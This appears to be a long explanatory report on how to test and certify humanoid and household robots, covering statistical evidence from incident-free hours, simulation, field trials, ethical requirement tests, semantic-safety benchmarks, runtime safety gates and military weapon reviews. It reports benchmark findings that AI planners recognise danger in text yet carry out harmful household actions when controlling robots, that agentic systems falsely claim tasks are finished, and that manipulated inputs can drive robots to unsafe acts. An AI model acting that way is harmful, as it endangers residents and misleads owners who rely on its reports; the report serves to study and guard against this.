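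According to *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), conventional walking controllers typically have no explicit estimate of how much disturbance the robot can take before it fails, so engineers often assess this only after deployment. Test methods are even less mature for robots on moving ground. *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (2026) found that researchers mostly choose their own platform motions and have not agreed on how to define stability on an accelerating surface. A maker that wants to put a humanoid on a ship or a train would therefore have to design most of the test itself.

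ISO has made more progress on walking performance. It has published ISO 18646-5, on the movement of legged service robots, according to *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The standard covers stairs, slopes and obstacles because a robot that walks well on level ground may do badly on them. It is a performance standard, so a good result is not a safety approval.

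In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a set of basic movement and handling tasks in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. It wants to give American makers test equipment so that they could run the tests themselves. In The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), Prather welcomed the plan because there was still no agreed way to measure what humanoids can do, and "marketing videos have filled the gap". But NIST plans to publish combined results and protect makers' identities where necessary, so buyers would learn what the industry can do but not necessarily how the robot they are considering performed.

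Even good scores on all these tests may be weak evidence of safety at work. Prather and Keller's report cautions that nobody has explicitly shown that humanoids that do well on predefined tests also do well on real jobs. Prather and Keller still expect a meaningful correlation and call for research into how uncertain it is. One reason for doubt is that a humanoid does several things at once. It may pass the walking test and the load test, then fall when it turns with a full tote and one foot on a loose mat. There are far more such combinations than anyone could write tests for. To find out how well scores predict safety, researchers would need makers to release test results together with records of falls and near misses at work.

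### What a clean record proves

A record without accidents can support a claim about safety, but it takes a very long record to support a strong one. If a robot has dangerous events at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability that it completes *n* hours without one is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

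This is why showing a rate below one in a million hours takes about three million clean hours, and why Agility's 65,000 could at best support a bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Each event that does occur makes the task longer:

| Dangerous events so far | Hours needed to show fewer than one per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |

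Five hundred robots each working 20 hours a day would reach three million hours in 300 days. If the maker changed the software every month, each version would run for only 300,000 hours, enough for a bound of one in 100,000.

The formula also assumes that the robots worked those hours in conditions similar to the ones the claim covers. Agility's robots worked behind barriers, so their record can provide evidence about worn joints, dropped totes or falls during that work, but hardly any about detecting people in an open aisle.

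The same problem arises within a single home. Suppose a robot runs for 65,000 hours but shares a room with someone for 5% of them. Only those 3,250 hours count as evidence for that mode, and they bound the rate of dangerous events at about one in 1,100 hours, 20 times weaker than the bound from all 65,000 hours. Speeds, loads and the people nearby also change with the mode, so a maker can transfer evidence between modes only for parts of the system that work in the same way under the same stresses. A motor's temperature record may carry over, for example, but the robot's record of avoiding people does not.

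Hours can also be the wrong unit for measuring test experience, especially for balance, because a robot that stands still all night logs eight safe hours without attempting a turn or an emergency stop. Makers should instead count the events that create the danger, such as steps on stairs, stops with a load and encounters with people.

The number of test sites also matters, because a thousand hours in one warehouse mostly repeat the same floor and layout. Even if Agility's nine customer sites were a random sample and none had a particular local problem, up to 28% of new sites could still have it, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of homes have a layout the robot cannot handle, a maker would have to test it in about 300 randomly chosen homes without finding such a layout.

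### What simulation can add

Simulated trials are cheap and let engineers test dangerous situations, such as a child suddenly appearing in front of a robot, without putting anyone at risk. China's new national standards include one for simulation platforms, which Beijing Daily compares to a shared virtual examination hall where different companies can run the same scenes under the same rules. This makes results comparable, but if the simulator models physical contact badly, the same error will affect the results for every robot.

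Simulators are usually weakest at modelling friction, soft objects, worn parts, sensor noise and people. For example, the stop monitor that Sun and colleagues trained missed many more unsafe states when they raised the floor friction. To check a simulator, engineers should write down its predictions before they run the real trials. If it predicts falls in 2% of turns and the real robot falls in 9 turns out of 100, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A simulator that matches the real trials in one set of conditions may still be wrong in others.

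Real trials are expensive, so testers usually run few of them. With 30 trials, a common method that assumes nothing about the pattern of results can estimate a success rate only to within about 25 percentage points. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulation to narrow that range without assuming that the simulator is accurate.

Their method tests each possible success rate by betting against it. Take the hypothesis that the robot succeeds half the time. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each real trial, stakes some of it on the outcome that the simulators consider more likely than the hypothesis does. The outcome *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the money is multiplied by

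1 + λ × (y − 0.5)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, there is at most a 5% chance that the money ever reaches 20 units. When it does, the tester rules the hypothesis out. The rates that survive form the confidence range.

If the simulator predicts a success rate of 75%, the most aggressive version of the method sets λ to 1, and each success multiplies the money by 1.5. Eight successes in a row are enough to rule out the 50% hypothesis. If the simulator predicts 95%, λ is 1.8, each success multiplies the money by 1.9, and five in a row are enough. If the simulator wrongly predicts mostly failures, the bets lose money, so the hypothesis takes longer to rule out and the range stays wide. A bad simulator therefore increases the number of trials needed but doesn't make the guarantee false. The tester can also look at the results after every trial and stop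 at any point, which would invalidate many ordinary methods.

Across their experiments, Chen and Weng's ranges were on average about 52% narrower than those of existing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. The experiments included a Unitree G1 humanoid that followed speed commands and a four-legged Unitree Go2 that was struck by a swinging pendulum under ASTM's draft push test. Only the G1 test used a physics simulation of the robot. For the pendulum test, Chen and Weng reanalysed recorded results and used invented probability distributions in place of simulators. The results support the statistical method, but they are weaker evidence that a realistic simulator of a falling robot would narrow the ranges as much.

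The method still needs millions of accident-free trials to show that an accident is very rare. If the hypothesis is that an accident happens in a fraction *p* of trials, the rules that keep the bet fair limit the gain from each accident-free trial to a factor of 1/(1 − p). Reaching 20 units then takes about 3/p such trials, however good the simulator is. For one accident in a million, that is again three million trials. Simulation can help engineers find and remove dangerous behaviour, but they should not add simulated hours to real ones as though they were the same evidence.

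### From the laboratory to the field

In the German study, Memmesheimer and colleagues tested each robot in a laboratory or closed-off space and later in a public place. Their tests show how results can change outside a controlled area.

| Robot and measure | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeper: coffee spills | Cleaned 10 of 10 | Spread the coffee around |
| Sweeper: floor covered per minute | 13.5 m² | 14.5 m² |
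| Litter collector: missed items | 7 in each of two runs | 7 of 23 on grass; 0 of 15 on gravel |
| Library robot: dialogue score | 35.7% | 43.2% |

The sweeper was slightly faster in the test where it made part of the floor dirtier, so a buyer who looked only at speed would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Its perfect score on coffee was not strong evidence either, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and all ten came from a single run.

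The litter robot missed items on the grass mostly because it steered around people, but also because some bottle caps had sunk into the lawn. Nobody disturbed it on the gravel. Responding safely to people can therefore lower a robot's task score, which gives makers a reason to weaken that response unless testers score safety separately. The researchers conclude that good performance elsewhere must not compensate for poor safety.

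The robot's log was a poor substitute for a controlled count. It listed 219 items collected during the run on the grass, where the researchers had put out and tracked only 23. Much of the difference was litter already in the park, but the software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts. A maker that counts near misses from its fleet's logs could make a similar mistake, so it needs people to check a sample against video.

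These numbers are far too small to estimate a general loss of performance. Each library score came from one conversation, and the rise in that score does not show that public places are easier, because the robot often misunderstood visitors, partly due to noise and an unreliable network. The safety evidence also has a gap. The panel ended its safety tests before the public phase, reasoning that the robots had not changed, but the paper describes them as continuously developed and says that nobody systematically recorded the software versions.

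None of the three was a legged humanoid or did chores in private homes, so a maker cannot use the study to estimate how much worse a learned policy performs in an unfamiliar kitchen. The maker has to measure the loss directly, preferably by changing one thing at a time, starting with the objects, then the lighting, the layout and finally the whole home. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 70%, a tester needs about 60 trials before the change and 60 after it, so 20 in each condition would be too few. The tester should also spread the trials over many homes, because 60 trials in one new kitchen mainly measure how well the robot works in that kitchen.

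### Hazards that arise without a fault

In the park, the camera missed the grill leg although no part had broken. ISO 21448, a standard for automated cars on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses this kind of hazard. It directs engineers to look for *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits of a design that works as intended, and for the *triggering conditions* that make them dangerous. For example, a camera's poor performance in glare is a functional insufficiency, and low sun through a kitchen window is a triggering condition.

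The standard classifies scenarios, meaning short sequences of events in a given setting, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers use analysis and tests to find unknown hazardous scenarios. They then change the design, restrict where the system may operate or add a safeguard until the remaining risk is acceptable. Prather and Keller recommend a similar analysis for humanoids and note that roboticists rarely do one.

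*Scenario coverage* is the share of relevant scenarios that the tests include. Suppose a home robot's ability to detect people depends on four factors: the person's posture, the lighting, the floor covering and what blocks the view. If each factor has three possible values, there are 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values, such as a crawling child in dim light. But if the robot fails to detect someone only when three particular values occur together, such as a crawling child in dim light behind a chair, the chance that those nine tests include that combination is only one in three. Full coverage of pairs can therefore give false reassurance. It also does not account for factors missing from the list, such as a blanket over the child.

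Engineers can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often a robot will meet a new type of encounter. If a pilot deployment records 10,000 encounters and 40 types occur exactly once, about 40 in every 10,000 future encounters will be of a type not seen in the pilot. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the encounters into types, and it does not distinguish harmless new types from dangerous ones. It is still a useful check when a maker believes its list of scenarios is complete.

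Scenario-based testing carries over from cars to robots better than the scenarios themselves do. Engineers can build a list of road scenarios from lanes, signs, traffic laws and decades of accident records. Building a list for a warehouse is fairly similar, since the operator can fix routes and lighting and train the staff. It is harder for homes, because they have no common layout, residents move the furniture, and there is no comparable record of robot accidents. A biped also needs more tests per scenario than a car, because testers have to trigger a stop in the middle of each scenario to see whether the robot falls.

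### Pilots, wider release and the people nearby

Some problems appear only when robots work among people who are not part of the test. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe around people. Erikk Cass argues in the same article that robots must learn from every unexpected situation and failure, though Cass's company, iMerit, has a commercial interest in selling data services. Prather and Keller also want the industry to keep gaining experience with humanoids near people, and their report warns against blocking the robots entirely while standards are missing.

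The objection is that the maker gains the data while bystanders bear part of the risk. A customer can read the terms and decline to buy, but a cleaner, a visitor or a toddler usually hasn't agreed to anything. The same IEEE report recommends having an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people. The two recommendations are compatible only if the early experience is gathered around trained workers. Agility takes roughly this route. In a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, its chief business officer says the company believes that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Industrial experience can improve the legs, the brakes and the safe stop before the robot enters a home, but it provides little evidence about safety around children.

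The size of each step in deployment largely determines how much risk bystanders bear. If a pilot has *n* encounters without harm, the true rate of harmful contact could still be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* encounters could include 3*m*/*n* harmful contacts. After 30,000 encounters without harm, another 30,000 could include three harmful contacts, and another 300,000 could include 30. Either outcome would be consistent with the pilot's results. Makers under pressure to fill orders have a strong incentive to take the larger step.

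Near misses let a team learn before anyone gets hurt. If a robot harms someone once in 10,000 encounters but comes dangerously close 50 times as often, the team would see a near miss about every 200 encounters. In a supervised pilot, each intervention to prevent a contact should count as a failure of the robot. If the maker leaves interventions out, the results will depend on the supervisor's skill and will not hold when the robot works unsupervised.

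Learning from deployment is easiest to justify in a pilot where the people nearby know about the robot and can refuse to take part without losing pay, the worst likely injury is minor, and a supervisor can stop the robot in time. A slow wheeled robot in a staffed warehouse can meet these conditions, but a legged humanoid in a home with a toddler cannot, because the child cannot consent and pressing a stop button does not prevent a fall that has already begun.

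## Checking ethical requirements and responses to harmful instructions

A home robot that never hits anyone can still tell its owner that the stove is off when it is on, send video of a guest to a company server, or hand a toddler hot coffee because somebody asked it to. Prather and Keller list several such risks for humanoids. A lifelike body encourages *overtrust*, in which people expect more intelligence and emotional understanding than the robot has. In care work, people may come to depend on the robot emotionally, and its constant sensing means it could be used for surveillance.

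Assessment starts by translating each broad ethical requirement into behaviour that an outsider could observe and count, because an assessor cannot test whether a robot is "ethical", only whether it did a particular thing it should never do.

### Turning four demands into tests

All the requirements and numbers below are illustrative, because no standard sets them. As before, 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%.

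| Demand | Requirement | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive | The robot never claims to be human, or to have finished a job that it has not finished | Testers hold 300 conversations that invite the first claim, and secretly spoil 300 chores before asking whether the job is done | No false claim in either set |
| Respect privacy | No image or sound leaves the robot without a resident's consent | For a week in a test flat, testers show the robot marked pictures and play marked sounds, then search its network traffic and the maker's servers | No marked item outside the robot |
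| Do not exploit attachment or overtrust | The robot never pleads with people to keep using it, and users know what it cannot do safely | Testers end 300 sessions or subscriptions; 60 new users, after a week, pick out the unsafe jobs from a list of ten | No pleading; at least 54 of the 60 users pick out every unsafe job |
| Treat people fairly | Spoken commands work for everyone to whom the maker sells the robot | Speakers from each of several groups, chosen by age, accent and speech impairment, give 200 commands | At least 180 of 200 commands understood in every group |

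False reports of finished work are probably the most common form of robot deception, and they can occur without any intent to deceive. An owner who goes to bed wrongly believing that the stove is off is in the same danger whether the robot lied or made a mistake. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose AI models, recommends that testers report how often a robot wrongly claims success, because such systems often declare a task complete too early. It also warns against using another AI model to judge the test, since AI judges also tend to report success wrongly.

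The privacy test requires the maker's cooperation because robots normally encrypt their traffic. A tester who watches only the home network can see how much data leaves but not what it contains. Sessions with a remote operator need a separate test, because the robot is designed to send images out during them.

Overtrust is harder to measure with a questionnaire than the table suggests, because people may know a robot's limits and still follow it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. A stricter test would have the robot give plainly bad advice in a harmless setting and count how many users follow it.

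The size of the difference a fairness test can detect depends on the number of trials. Two hundred commands per group will usually reveal that a robot understands 90% of one group's commands but only 80% of another's. A tester would need about 2,300 encounters with each group to reveal that the robot's camera misses wheelchair users 2% of the time and other people 1% of the time. The criterion sets a minimum score for every group instead of requiring equal scores, because a maker could equalise the scores by making the robot worse for everyone.

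### What the existing standards certify

The British guide BS 8611, which BSI first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, applies ordinary risk assessment to *ethical harm*, meaning damage to people's psychological wellbeing, to society or to the environment. The first edition lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, loss of privacy and addiction to the robot. For each hazard, the maker estimates the risk, chooses a way to reduce it and decides how to check the result.

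For a companion robot used by a widower who lives alone, the hazard is emotional dependence, and the harm might be that he stops seeing his friends. The maker could have the robot suggest phone calls and end long conversations, then test whether this works by comparing how often a group of users see other people before and after three months with the robot. BS 8611 helps a maker think of such hazards, but it gives recommendations rather than requirements. A laboratory therefore has no pass mark to certify against, and "complies with BS 8611" can mean little more than that somebody did the assessment.

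IEEE 7001, on transparency, comes closer to providing a test. It defines levels from 0 to 5 separately for different audiences, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, a manual with example scenarios earns level 1, and interactive training material level 2. At level 3 the robot must answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 "what would you do if this happened?" Level 5 requires explanations that continue during operation and adapt to the user. A tester can ask those questions and check whether the robot answers. But whoever specifies the system chooses which level it must meet. A fluent answer from a language model also may not give the real reason for the movement, so the tester should compare it with the robot's logs.

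| Instrument | What an assessor can confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | The maker looked for ethical hazards and planned responses | Whether the robot behaves as planned |
| IEEE 7000 | The maker asked affected people about their values and traced these into requirements | Whether it chose good requirements, or met them |
| IEEE 7001 | The level of transparency for each audience | Which level is enough |
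| IEEE 7002 | The maker manages personal data through a defined privacy process | Whether a particular robot leaks data |
| IEEE 7003 | The maker looked for and documented unwanted bias | How much difference between groups is acceptable |
| IEEE 7014 | The maker considered the ethics of simulated empathy | Whether users become dependent |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product meets criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Physical safety, and hazards outside the four topics |

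Most of these instruments deal with the design process. Two makers could both conform to IEEE 7000 but sell robots that behave differently, because they interviewed different families and ranked privacy and safety in opposite orders. A process certificate remains meaningful when the software changes, because it describes how the company works. A behaviour test applies only to the version tested, but unlike a process certificate, it would catch a robot lying about the stove.

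CertifAIEd falls between them. Assessors authorised by IEEE examine a particular product against criteria in the four areas, and a product that passes receives a mark. Much of the evidence consists of documents and governance arrangements, so a buyer should ask which criteria the assessor confirmed by watching the robot. China's proposed mandatory ethics standard may go further, because an assessor could time a robot's reminders that it is a robot to check that they are frequent enough. Xinhua reports that the industry ministry's August plan also calls for standards on ethical requirements, so more such standards may follow.

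### Easy instructions with dangerous results

If a robot arm puts a plastic container on a hot stove, the container melts and may catch fire, even if the robot stays within all its physical limits. Researchers call avoiding such results *semantic safety*, because the danger depends on what the objects are and what state they are in.

Definitions taken from machine safety cover only part of this. *ANNIE* derives three levels of violation from the collaborative-robot document ISO/TS 15066: *critical* if the robot brings a hazardous tool too close to a person, *dangerous* if the hand or an object moves too fast, and *risky* if the robot touches something forbidden. Its benchmark applies them to nine scenarios with more than 2,400 recorded sequences. These violations are easy to measure, and the definitions sensibly separate harm from failure, so stalling does not count as a violation. But they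 would flag the container on the stove only if the stove was already on the forbidden list.

Google DeepMind has built a series of tests named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, in which a model is given a scene and an instruction and must judge whether the instruction is desirable. The model does this with or without a "constitution", a list of written rules such as Asimov's three laws.

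*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a test that draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images with a stated limit of the robot, such as the heaviest object it can lift. In September 2025 the three leading models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. When models had to point only at objects that respected the robot's limits, violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Those models are now old and their scores outdated, but models still answer well in text and do worse on tasks closer to action.

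The latest in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a second model, which moves the robot. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether the first model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when unsure. The announcement gives no scores for this test. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. These results come from the model's maker, which helped design the tests.

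### Knowing the danger and doing it anyway

The best current evidence comes from outside the companies. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 dangerous household scenes in simulation, based on housing and product safety standards and insurance surveys, plus 12 similar scenes with no danger. In one dangerous scene, the robot is told to put a tissue box on the stove while the burner is lit. None of the tasks in the dangerous scenes can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them. The researchers use the simulator, rather than another AI model, to check whether the harmful state occurred.

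The researchers gave each model the same instructions in two ways. First they asked only whether carrying them out would be risky. Then they let the model control a robot arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place". The table shows seven of the twelve models that plan in this way.

| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
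| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

GPT-6 Luna recognised more of the risks than any of the other six models but still caused harm in almost two-thirds of its runs. A certifier who tested only its written answers would have passed it, even though it was one of the worst performers. Qwen's low harm rate is misleading because the model failed to complete the task in nearly 94% of runs. It would probably become dangerous if its motor skills improved without an improvement in its judgement.

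In about half of all harmful runs, the model's notes included neither the victim nor the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, identified a danger in about two-thirds of its harmful runs and tried to work around it, for example by placing medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". Poisoning was the worst category overall, with refusals in 6.7% of runs and harm in 61.1%, presumably because putting a closed bottle on a table looks harmless.

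Vision-language-action models almost never declined harmful instructions. Additional training on harmless demonstrations made one of them, π0.5, better at its tasks but also raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%.

These figures cannot be converted directly into accident rates, because the scenes are deliberately dangerous, the simulator has no real heat or breakage, and the instructions to the models did not mention safety. When the researchers reminded the models that the people and animals were living beings, average harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Nobody knows how often a family gives a robot such an instruction. If it happened once a month and the robot performed like the best refuser in the table, it would create a harmful situation about three times a year.

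Tests on physical robots have found similar results. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a benchmark called RoboHarm, in which six frontier models refused 72% of dangerous requests in text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. RoboHarm has only five tasks, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks.

Training can greatly reduce how often a robot completes dangerous tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a policy only on safe tasks and then tested it on closely matched dangerous ones. On a real robot, the policy completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks, but only 0.4% after training that included refusals. Its success on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4% compared with 46.0%. In tasks involving a baby, dangerous completions dropped from 82% to none in 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. An assessor would also want tests on dangers unlike any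 in the training data, since a policy can learn to refuse a particular list of tasks without learning what makes them dangerous.

A low completion rate on dangerous tasks is weak evidence of safety on its own. *HazardArena* notes that a robot may begin a dangerous procedure and fail only because it drops something. Reports should therefore count refusals, safe completions, serious violations and needless refusals separately, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends. The same survey describes RT-Safe, a test in which the simulated world either paused while the model was computing, as it does in many simulated tests, or kept moving, as a real home would. On difficult routes, letting the world move increased collisions twelvefold and cut safe successes from 19.8% to 0.7%.

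Several studies, including *ANNIE*, have shown that deliberately manipulated instructions or inputs can also lead robots to unsafe acts.

### Checks between the planner and the motors

If the planner cannot be relied on to refuse, engineers can put a separate check between it and the motors. This works like runtime assurance, but the check must assess the meaning of an action as well as its speed and position. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, lists several designs. One, Safety Chip, compares proposed actions with rules about order and timing, blocks violations and prompts the planner to try again. Another, CORE, works closer to the motors and filters the controller's commands to keep the robot out of regions that CORE identifies as unsafe in the camera image.

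Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a complete layer of this kind. Every skill, such as grasping, carries a machine-readable description of its risks and the permissions it needs. When the planner requests the skill, the layer takes these steps:

- It checks whether the robot may use the skill in its present surroundings.
- It allows, changes, denies or escalates the request. For example, it may permit a grasp near people but reduce the speed and force.
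- It watches the movement and interrupts if a limit is broken or something unexpected happens.
- It tries to recover, or asks a person to decide.

In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during movement, and recovered from 90.7% of failures. Two simpler designs that only check requests beforehand intercepted unauthorised actions equally well, but they cannot detect problems that arise later.

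Those results are weaker than they look because the researchers themselves set the probability that the layer detects most violations in the simulation, so the 61.3% largely reflects those settings. At the highest setting, detection rose to 96.4%. The researchers say they used lower settings because of false alarms, but they do not report how many the highest setting would cause. The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, its worst result and the one that matters most for robots among people. Qin and colleagues explain that it watches for people only when someone has told it that humans share the space, which is the wrong default for a home.

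They also report that 22.2% of violations continued unsafely. With the 61.3% that the layer detected, that leaves about a sixth in neither group. Most of these are probably cases where a person's approach was ignored, since the gap nearly disappears at settings high enough to switch on the check for approaching people. If so, the 22.2% figure leaves out many of the events that an assessor would care about most.

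*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that takes the scene into account. Its three gates cover the user's instruction before planning begins, each proposed action, and steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. At each gate, a fast decision model uses the current camera images to give a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a threshold. Each approval applies to only one step.

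The team chose its design for speed. When it tried an ordinary language model as the gatekeeper, each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more, adding over three minutes to a task like moving a cup. Qin and colleagues' rule checks take less than a millionth of a second, but they rely on labels rather than observations of objects such as the stove.

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Some require the robot to refuse, while others require it to take a safer route, react to a cat jumping into the laundry basket, or remember that a pan was just on the heat. Without the gates, harm rates for six leading models ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. With the gates, the rate fell for all six, and four models caused no harm on the physical robot. If the team ran each physical task once, thirteen runs without harm are compatible with a harm rate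 of up to 21%. Some models also became so cautious around real people that they had difficulty working with them, which had not happened in similar simulated scenes.

None of these designs is a safety function in the sense of PL d. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the model card for the predecessor of its newest planner, tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work. An assessor can accept such a gate as an extra layer that makes harm rarer, but the stop function still needs conventional protection. The worst household hazards also need conventional protection where possible. For example, a stove that switches itself off protects the tissue box even if both the planner and the gate fail.

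### Proving that a robot follows an ethical rule

Some researchers write ethical rules explicitly and verify that the robot obeys them. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with an internal simulator that predicted how each of the robot's possible moves would affect it and a second robot, which stood in for a human. If the second robot was heading for a hole, the first moved to intercept it. This worked with one stand-in, but with two the robot kept switching between them, and in 14 of 33 trials both fell in.

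Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then rebuilt the decision-making part so that a model checker could examine it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) extended the approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* to cases where a machine has only bad options. The designer ranks the principles, and the checker proves that the machine never picks a plan that breaks a higher-ranked principle when another available plan would break only a lower-ranked one.

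Suppose a home robot ranks injury to people as worst, then injury to animals, then damage to property. It is carrying a vase when a child crawls in front of it and a cat lies down behind it. It can walk into the child, step back onto the cat, or drop the vase. A proof can establish that the robot drops the vase in every such case, and an assessor can read the ranking and object to it, but neither is possible with a learned policy.

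Like other proofs about robots, this one depends on correct perception. If the robot mistakes the child for a cushion, it will keep walking while still following its rules. The ranking also depends on accurately predicting where the pieces of the falling vase will go. The rules need protection too, because Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that small changes could make a robot that helps people compete with them or act aggressively. The method therefore suits a short list of firm rules that constrain a learned planner, provided that the planner cannot rewrite them.

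### Can anyone certify ethics?

The main objection is that values conflict and measurement can't settle which should take priority. A bathroom camera might detect that an older resident has fallen, but it also films them undressed. Testing whether a robot treats disabled people fairly requires sensitive data about disability. Requiring a robot to keep repeating "I am a robot" protects most people from deception, but it could distress someone with dementia who takes comfort in the robot and forgets each reminder. A committee that writes one answer into a standard makes a moral choice for households whose circumstances it doesn't know.

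An "ethical AI" label could also do harm. If people already follow a robot they have just seen fail, the label is likely to make them trust it even more, including in situations nobody tested. The makers with the most to gain from the label may also choose the easiest way to get it, which is to submit documents or written answers.

Many of a robot's duties involve no deep ethical conflict. Hardly anyone defends a robot that falsely claims to have turned off the stove, secretly uploads video from a bedroom, or puts bleach beside a baby's bottle. Product safety rules have always prohibited such things one at a time, without first requiring agreement on what makes a good life. An assessor can test a robot for each of these behaviors and publish the number of trials and failures.

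This reply seems right for minimum duties, but a certificate based on it would cover much less than the word "ethical" implies. The certificate should name each duty, the software version and the people who took part in the tests, and should make no claim about the robot's character. Where values conflict, it can record the maker's choice, for instance that the bathroom camera is off by default and only the resident can turn it on. A resident who disagrees can then buy a different robot or change the setting. Visitors don't have that choice, which is a reason for legislators, not makers, to set the duties that protect people who never agreed to live with the robot.

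## Reviewing robots for military use

People in a war zone have even less choice about the robots around them than visitors to a home do, and most civilian robot rules do not protect them. ISO 13482 and the draft ISO 25785-1 leave out military robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for defence. An army that buys an ordinary warehouse humanoid for a depot still gets a product built to civilian rules. But if a contractor redesigns the robot to carry ammunition to a trench, the army has to judge its safety by other means.

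Armed forces check a new weapon in three main ways: lawyers review whether soldiers could lawfully use it, national policy determines which officials must approve it, and military testers supply the evidence. The government that wants the robot also approves it, whereas in civilian certification an outside body can refuse approval.

### What reviewers ask, and who signs

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether soldiers could use it lawfully in the expected conditions.

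For a humanoid with a rifle, the review's first three questions are easy to answer because rifles are lawful. The review therefore depends on what aims the rifle, and on where and against whom the robot would use it. A useful approval would limit the weapon to stated conditions, much as an operating domain limits a robot.

The protocol does not say who must sign the review. In practice, military lawyers advise the minister or commander who decides. The state need not publish the result or let anyone inspect it. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

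American policy on autonomy is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier edition never used the phrase "human in the loop" either. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes through these steps:

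1. *Before formal development,* the team shows how the design allows that judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and limits the consequences of failure. It also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering sign, as does the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. *During testing,* engineers verify the hardware and software. Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who take countermeasures.
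3. *Before fielding,* officials examine the test results, the controls, the operators' training and the final legal review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman sign again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive's 2023 edition added a flowchart and a working group without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA.

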